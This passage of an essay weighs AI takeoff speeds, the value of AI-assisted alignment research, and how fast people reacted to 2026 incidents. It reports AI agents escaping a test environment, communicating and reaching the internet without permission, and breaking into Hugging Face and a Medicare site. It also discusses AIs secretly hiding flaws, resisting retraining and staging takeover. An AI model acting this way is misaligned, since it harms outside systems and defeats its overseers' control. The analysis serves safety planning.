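This also creates a problem for anyone who expects both a slow takeoff and superintelligence within two or three years, because the great acceleration in growth should already be under way. Someone who sees no sign of it can conclude that superintelligence is further off or that the takeoff will be fast. Christiano said in 2021 that if a Dyson sphere appeared as early as 2025, important assumptions behind his prediction would have failed.

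### When AI has to build its own factories

A takeoff could last for years if better software isn't enough. Suppose a million AI researchers soon run out of ideas they can test on the existing chips. To go further they need more chips, which need new chip factories, which need precise machines, power stations and people or robots to build them all. AI can speed up each of these steps, but the researchers still have to wait for the new chips. Astral Codex Ten compares this to taking the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even with everyone's help, it would take centuries to build up the coal, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchip industries that the aircraft needs.

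For this reason, Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. The baseline, one year of progress per year, is the average pace at which fields such as batteries, materials and robotics have advanced over the last 20 years. The question is how far above that baseline the rate rises once AI can do all the scientists' thinking.

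If software comes first, the number barely moves while AI is becoming superintelligent, because the progress is confined to data centres. It then rises sharply as the AI takes only months, weeks or even days to develop technology that would have taken people centuries, including molecular nanotechnology. If AI has to automate the whole chain from mines to chips, the number starts rising earlier and climbs more gradually. People see new factories and robots before AI can fully replace scientists, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Planned Obsolescence suggests that most people who aren't worried about AI probably expect neither, and think automated science would only speed up progress modestly or keep it from slowing.

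For nanotechnology, the consequences are quite different. Take titotal's guess that it needs at least 60 years at the pace of 2023, and suppose that the pace of physical technology doubles every year:

| Year of the takeoff | Years of progress made that year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 16 | 30 |
| 5 | 32 | 62 |

Nanotechnology arrives near the end of the fifth year. By the end of the third, laboratories have done 14 years' worth of work, which might give them reliable tools and a longer list of reactions. By the end of the fourth, they are halfway to nanotechnology. Chemists, companies and governments can follow this progress and buy much of the equipment. In the software-first version, the field has advanced by only a year or two when superintelligence appears, and the other 58 years of progress happen in weeks, perhaps inside one organisation.

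Still, gradual progress doesn't guarantee that many groups will have nanotechnology. In the first year of the table, a group that is six months ahead leads by one year of ordinary progress. In the fifth year, the same six months amount to a lead of 16 years. Self-copying also has a threshold, because a machine depends on a supplier until it can make all of its own parts, even if it already makes 99% of them. The last step could therefore be sudden even if everything before it was slow. But rivals would know roughly what was coming, and would have had a year or two to get used to each generation of technology before the next arrived.

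AI 2027 falls between these two pictures. Its intelligence explosion happens in software, so factories don't limit it, but its superintelligence then needs two years of construction instead of a few weeks. In the slower loop that Astral Codex Ten attributes to sceptics, chip supply and building times both limit AI, so the whole process would take decades.

Which of these is right depends on how far AI research can go without new hardware, and that isn't clear. Davidson's middle setting allowed for serious delays and still produced an explosion. According to Astral Codex Ten, he could remove the explosion by assuming that extra researchers hardly help, or that the few tasks AI can't do hold up nearly everything else. Neither assumption fits past economic data very well, but that data may not be much of a guide, because no economy has ever gained 100 million researchers at once.

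### The record to late 2026

Measured broadly, AI has improved steadily. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) it scores OpenAI's newest model at 167, compared with 150 for the best model of August 2025. That is about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024 and about twice the rate before then.

Progress on a single test can look much more abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score was 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July and 63% in September. Someone who watched only this test would think a sudden takeoff had begun.

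The two results are compatible. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts near zero and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 might produce a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes everything, though the rate of improvement is the same. Steady progress on an index therefore doesn't rule out a sudden effect on the world, and a jump on one test doesn't show that the underlying ability jumped.

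The development of coding assistants gives Christiano's view some support. In 2021, just after OpenAI released its programming model Codex, he called it useless and predicted a series of bad assistants, each slightly better than the last, which would greatly speed up programming before the end. This is roughly what happened. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if it made a massive leap within two. Because his prediction allowed almost any outcome, this one doesn't contradict him but gives his view little support.

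OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly, but over several years. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) puts its annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. Kokotajlo and colleagues had forecast revenue of $35 billion for OpenBrain for all of 2026, which now looks about right or a little low. Sales may also understate what AI is worth to its users because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value of its product.

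But even $70 billion is less than a thousandth of world output. If it tripled every year, it would take about three years to pass 1%. World growth has stayed within its usual range, with no visible effect from AI and no sign of a four-year doubling. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth before the end, and Christiano would expect it too if superintelligence is still many years away, so we can't yet tell from growth which of them is right.

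World economic growth will become a better test of Christiano's view if AI keeps improving. Suppose the world economy grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026. For output to double over the four years to the end of 2028, it would then have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028, which would be easy to see. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2028 without such a doubling, Christiano would have been wrong about the order of events.

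Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a sign that would settle the matter sooner. Christiano proposed a single year of 10% growth in world output before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, but agreed that if AI clearly caused it, Christiano's view would seem to be coming true. They found no early sign for Yudkowsky's view, though he said that in some sad scenarios Christiano might declare him right six months before the end.

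## What people could do with hours and with months

AI that speeds up AI research could also speed up research on making AI safe. Much of it is about alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its makers intended. In an online discussion of a MIRI essay, an AI safety researcher estimated how much alignment work AI could do during a takeoff.

He imagined a company whose AIs are better than the best human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research that people do on computers. Together they do three million years of human work in each calendar year, and each copy thinks about 50 times as fast as a person. The company puts a fifth of them, or about 12,000 copies, on alignment and uses the rest to build better AI. Over t years:

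work on alignment = 3,000,000 × 0.2 × t

thinking time for each copy = 50 × t

| Calendar time | Years of work on alignment | Thinking time for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 820 | 25 days |
| 2 weeks | 23,000 | 1.9 years |
| 2 months | 100,000 | 8 years |
| 9 months | 450,000 | 37.5 years |

He warned that his starting figures were very uncertain. But the difference between the top and bottom rows is so large that it would remain even if those figures contained big errors. In 25 days, 12,000 good researchers could find a great many software bugs, but they would be much less likely to solve a problem that nobody understands, especially if each idea has to build on the one before.

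The top row is also too generous. The calculation assumes that the AIs' capabilities stay the same throughout, which is roughly right for a few weeks of a slow takeoff. In a 12-hour takeoff, the AI at noon is far more capable than the one at nine in the morning, and nobody knows whether a safety result about the earlier one applies to the later one. People would also have to check the results at human speed, and in 12 hours a person might read a few of the reports.

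The need for experiments also limits what people could do. The researcher expected little computing power to be available for each year of AI work, though purely theoretical work could go on for a very long time. If testing an alignment method takes a 30-day training run, people could run two tests in a row in two months but couldn't finish even one in 12 hours.

He concluded that anyone who still expects disaster from this starting point must think that takeoff is very fast, that alignment is very hard, or that alignment research mostly has to wait for computing power.

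### If the AIs cannot be trusted

The estimate assumes that the AIs are trustworthy, meaning that they try hard to give the right answer even to vague, philosophical questions on which nobody can check them. The researcher thought there was about a 40% chance that AIs at this level would be secretly working against their makers if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. In that case, the table shows how much time the AIs would have to hide flaws in the next AI, and a longer takeoff would give them more time.

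A contributor to the MIRI essay thought the argument came close to assuming its conclusion. An AI that can do original work on open-ended problems may already be dangerous, so a company would have to solve much of the alignment problem before it could safely use AI to solve the rest. The contributor also saw no reason to think AI would help more with safety than with making AI more powerful, or that safety would take less work. While a fifth of the AIs do 100,000 years of work on alignment, the others do 400,000 years of work on building their successors.

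The researcher replied that the disagreement was then about an earlier and perhaps easier problem, how to align AIs of roughly human level, which lack the most frightening abilities of a superintelligence. People could study how these AIs behave, correct them and try again several times. He also thought trustworthy AIs might advise the company to change the split, or to use its lead over its rivals to gain more time.

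This reply is reasonable for a takeoff of months. In a takeoff of hours, people would not have time to train a corrected version, so they would have to fix any flaws in roughly human-level AIs before it began.

### Work that AI may not be able to speed up

Some people doubt that even years would be enough. Another AI safety researcher, who collaborates with the AI Futures Project, said he understood Yudkowsky to expect that people would fail even if they stopped for ten years with AGI to help them. The researcher disagreed with that view. A participant in the same discussion thought Yudkowsky would see noticeably better odds with those ten years but would still bet on failure.

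This participant's first reason was that AI companies might not do the work needed to control their AIs for that long. The second was that alignment may depend on difficult philosophical questions, about what goals and intelligence are, that people can only partly hand over to AI. The participant put the chance of this at about 60%, and thought such work would also take a lot of serial time. Someone else would have liked humanity to spend a thousand years on the problem, and sees both three years and ten years as emergencies, much as a couple who have just met would be rushed if they had to decide about marriage this week or next month.

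How much this matters depends on the share of the work that only people can do. Suppose that solving alignment would take people 30 years, and that AI can do part of the work 50 times as fast:

| Share of the work AI can do | Calendar time |
|---|---|
| All of it | 7 months |
| 99% | 11 months |
| 90% | 3.5 years |
| Half | 15 years |

The 30 years are invented, but Amdahl's law would apply to any long project. To finish within a nine-month takeoff, AI would have to do about 99.5% of the work, leaving people about eight weeks to understand what the AIs have found and decide whether to believe it. If people need longer, the project will not finish in time.

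A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI was even less hopeful about using AI to solve alignment. He expected AIs that are only slightly superhuman to admit that they are stuck, make no visible progress, be confidently wrong, or realise that helping is not in their interest. He thought an AI too dull to notice that its goals differ from ours would probably be too dull to solve the problem.

Nobody knows yet whether that is true. An AI can be excellent at mathematics without having thought much about its own goals. If a takeoff lasts for months, people can set such AIs to work on alignment and find out. They might learn that the plan is failing while they can still stop. A takeoff of hours would leave no time for this work.

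The researcher who works with the AI Futures Project also answered the argument about serial time. Even if there were a 15% chance that alignment needs an enormous amount of it, the researcher argued, a long pause would not be the only thing worth working on, because people could still do a great deal in the other 85% of cases. Another participant argued similarly that a thousand-year pause might be best for humanity, but ten years could be a better goal if governments are much more likely to agree to it.

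### Whether superintelligence is only dangerous if it comes fast

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will have only one real chance to align a superintelligence, because one with the wrong goals will take over and nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Clara Collier's 2025 review of the book, *More Was Possible*, replies that this argument assumes a radical jump in AI's abilities. She argues that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people can learn from weaker AIs and will have more than one chance.

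She noted that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but AI has spent years in that range. She also reported that Yudkowsky, replying to an earlier draft of her review, said his argument does not depend on a fast takeoff.

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, defended the book in a reply to Clara Collier. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid on course for the Earth. Engineers' experience of building spacecraft would help them deflect it, but they would still get only one attempt. He welcomed a long, slow period of practice on weaker AIs, but thought that practice on an easier problem differs from a second attempt at the hard one. He also pointed out that Sable, the AI in the book's story, does not become vastly superintelligent until after people have lost control.

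Collier then withdrew her claim that the book relies on an intelligence explosion, saying it had been too strong. She still thought Sable's story needs a large jump, because Sable gains both the ability and the desire to escape in a single night. Some of the book's defenders answered that Sable is only somewhat better than earlier AIs, which had already thought about how to avoid retraining. She asked why, in that case, people would learn nothing useful from the methods that had restrained those earlier AIs.

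Yudkowsky's colleague answered this with an analogy to a ruler who believes that his general can never stage a coup, because the general's army grows by only one soldier a day. The army eventually becomes large enough for a coup. The ruler can test the general's loyalty while the army is small, but he learns little about what the general will do when he can win.

This is a good argument that gradual progress does not make AI safe, but a less convincing one that gradual progress makes no difference. Generals often misjudge their strength, and some act too early. If AIs improve over years, one of them may try to seize power and fail, which would give people real evidence of the danger. Harms accepted that people might learn something useful from this, though he did not think it would amount to experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. If AI goes from harmless to unstoppable within an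 afternoon, an AI is very unlikely to make its attempt too early.

Collier also questioned whether every superintelligence could take over the world. The biologists she asked doubted that an AI could do the engineering in such stories without many rounds of slow experiments. If they are right, the number of chances people get depends on the build-out time as well as the takeoff length. If an AI became superintelligent overnight but needed two years of laboratory work, it might make a mistake during those years, and people might catch it. They would have no such opportunity if the AI had nanotechnology within days.

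Another critic of the book doubted that there would ever be a single decisive AI. He expected many generations of AI to take over more and more of the world's work, with people correcting each generation's faults in the next, as they have done with chatbots. One reply was that people might become unable to turn back long before any AI openly took control. Little of the stock market's value depended on AI five years ago, but enough does now that people cite the risk of a crash as a reason not to stop AI development.

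An AI safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares more or less accepts that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods in a world like today's. But Yudkowsky and Soares often leave out those conditions. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, powerful AI may have been in use for years, and researchers may have seen it do many harmful things that nobody intended. He thinks this period offers many chances to reduce the risk, and that their book says almost nothing about it.

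The length of the takeoff affects how long this period lasts. His objection is strong if the change takes years, but it loses most of its force if AI goes from roughly its present level to superintelligence in hours, because that would happen in a world like ours. Harms conceded that the book does not show that death is certain, because nobody can know how good alignment research will be by then. The claim that superintelligence is very dangerous therefore does not depend on a fast takeoff, but without one it is much harder to defend the claim that people are certain to fail.

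### The case for a longer intelligence explosion

MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks people should try to slow the intelligence explosion. He expects the year after AI takes over AI research to bring as much progress in the field as three to five years do at the current rate, though he gives a much larger explosion a 10–20% chance. He hopes people can align an AI slightly below human level, use it to help align one at human level, and then use both to align a stronger one. Each step takes time, so he cares more about how the explosion goes than when it starts.

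Time could be much more valuable during the explosion than before it. A month's delay before AI can do research gives people one more month of human work. By the researcher's figures, if the company stopped improving its 60,000 fast copies for a month and put them all on alignment, they would do 250,000 years of work, and each would have about four years to think. That is two and a half times as much work as they would do in two months with only a fifth of them on alignment.

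One commenter attributed a plan of this kind to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Under this plan, AI companies would let AI speed up research about 30-fold, then stop making it more capable until they had solved alignment. In AI 2027, research reaches roughly that speed about four months before superintelligence. If the takeoff took 12 hours, someone would have to recognise the moment to stop within minutes.

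MacAskill warns that stopping the leading companies could let others catch up, so that more of them are racing when development resumes. A company two months ahead can stop for two months without falling behind. To stop for longer, it needs an agreement with its competitors, and probably with foreign governments.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make such an agreement now. As Collier reports, they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Harms puts the price of eight such chips at over $200,000, so the rule would not affect most people, but it would affect companies that train their best AIs on tens of thousands of chips. Collier wrote that it would "tank the global economy", while Harms thought that ordinary economic growth could continue. Inspectors cannot find and count the world's chips in hours. They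 could do some of this work in nine months, but only if governments had already agreed on the rules.

MacAskill also makes an argument that seems to point the other way. He leans slightly towards thinking that faster AI progress would be good at the moment, though he says he keeps changing his mind. If the explosion begins sooner, there will be fewer chips in the world, so better software alone will not take AI as far. Further progress will have to wait for new chips and data centres, which take longer to build and are easier for governments to control. People would also notice the danger earlier.

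He adds that this holds only until somebody has nanotechnology, because chips and factories could then be built quickly. A short build-out time would therefore remove one of the main limits on AI progress, as well as giving an AI new weapons.

In an extreme version of the argument, he suggests that it would have been good if researchers had found software as efficient as the human mind in the 1950s, when computers had very little computing power. One reader objected that this would have started an intelligence explosion, however slow, before anyone had thought about alignment. The same objection applies today on a smaller scale, because starting the explosion a year earlier gives people a year less to prepare. An earlier start is worth it only if it makes the explosion much longer, and nobody knows how much longer it would be.

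### How fast people reacted in 2026

Extra months help only if people notice what is happening. Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long it can take to notice that an AI is doing something its makers did not intend.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a detailed report on the incident, which included several earlier warnings:

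| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system, and took it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again |
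| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected this activity with the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its own agents were responsible. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI did not yet know this when it contacted Hugging Face about the attack on July 16. He also reports that the agents gained administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers in under 13 hours.

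Hugging Face reacted faster. With help from a Chinese AI model, it ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. So people can stop an attack before they know who is behind it. But the victim can only close its own systems, and someone has to trace the attack to its source before anyone can switch off the AI.

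The other incident took much longer to come to light. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

| Step | Time taken |
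|---|---|
| From the breach (June 19) until OpenAI had recorded it (by August 12) | up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare (September 10) | at least 29 days |
| From the email until the agency's security team saw it | almost 36 hours |
| From the email until the prime minister's office heard about it | 9 days |

These are Australian dates. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the breach to June 18, the US date at the time. The email arrived 83 days after the breach, and the prime minister's office learned of it 92 days after. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public a few days later and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government.

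Part of the delay is understandable. The website held no sensitive information, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI found the breach only because it searched billions of earlier agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. People would respond much faster to an AI that shut down a power station. But a superintelligence planning a takeover would have good reason to look harmless for as long as possible, so the slow discovery of a minor breach may be more relevant than the response to a power cut.

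At these response speeds, a 12-hour takeoff would be over before the Australian agency read its email. In a two-week takeoff, OpenAI would have five days left after tracing the attack to its agents. In a nine-month takeoff, a 92-day delay would use up a third of the time. In the AI 2027 scenario, if that delay began in August 2027, when OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher, the government would hear about the problem in November, when OpenBrain has a superintelligent one.

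New laws would take longer still. According to Information Age, the breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Even if parliament passed it in January, that would be more than six months after the breach.

### Why months may not be enough

In AI 2027's race ending, people have nine months and still lose control, because of the race with China, the company's secrecy and the AI's deception. Collier thinks this is an important difference from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because the people in AI 2027 fail for ordinary human reasons and someone in their position could have succeeded.

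These problems all make a longer takeoff less valuable. A company that is racing will probably use an extra month to build a stronger AI. If it keeps its progress secret, the government and outside researchers may lose most of the time that a slower takeoff would have given them. And if the AI is deceptive, the safety research it does may make people more confident without making them safer.

Harms thinks something similar is already happening, with developers seeing a steady trickle of warning signs but none alarming enough to make most of them change course. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert on June 27 and correctly linked it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but advised that the test could continue. They had two weeks before the agents broke into another company. OpenAI admits in hindsight that it could have acted sooner on some of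 the early signs, and says its incident-response leaders had not understood what the agents' messages to one another meant.

A company can prepare for such a case by setting a rule in advance. For example, it could program its systems to stop a test whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission, and to restart it only after a senior person approves. The stop would take seconds, so it could help even in a takeoff lasting hours, provided it triggered before the AI could get around it. It would also stop many harmless tests, and a company in a race would be tempted to switch it off. If people had months, they could investigate each alarm and improve the rule, but if they had only hours, they would have to rely on the rule they already had.
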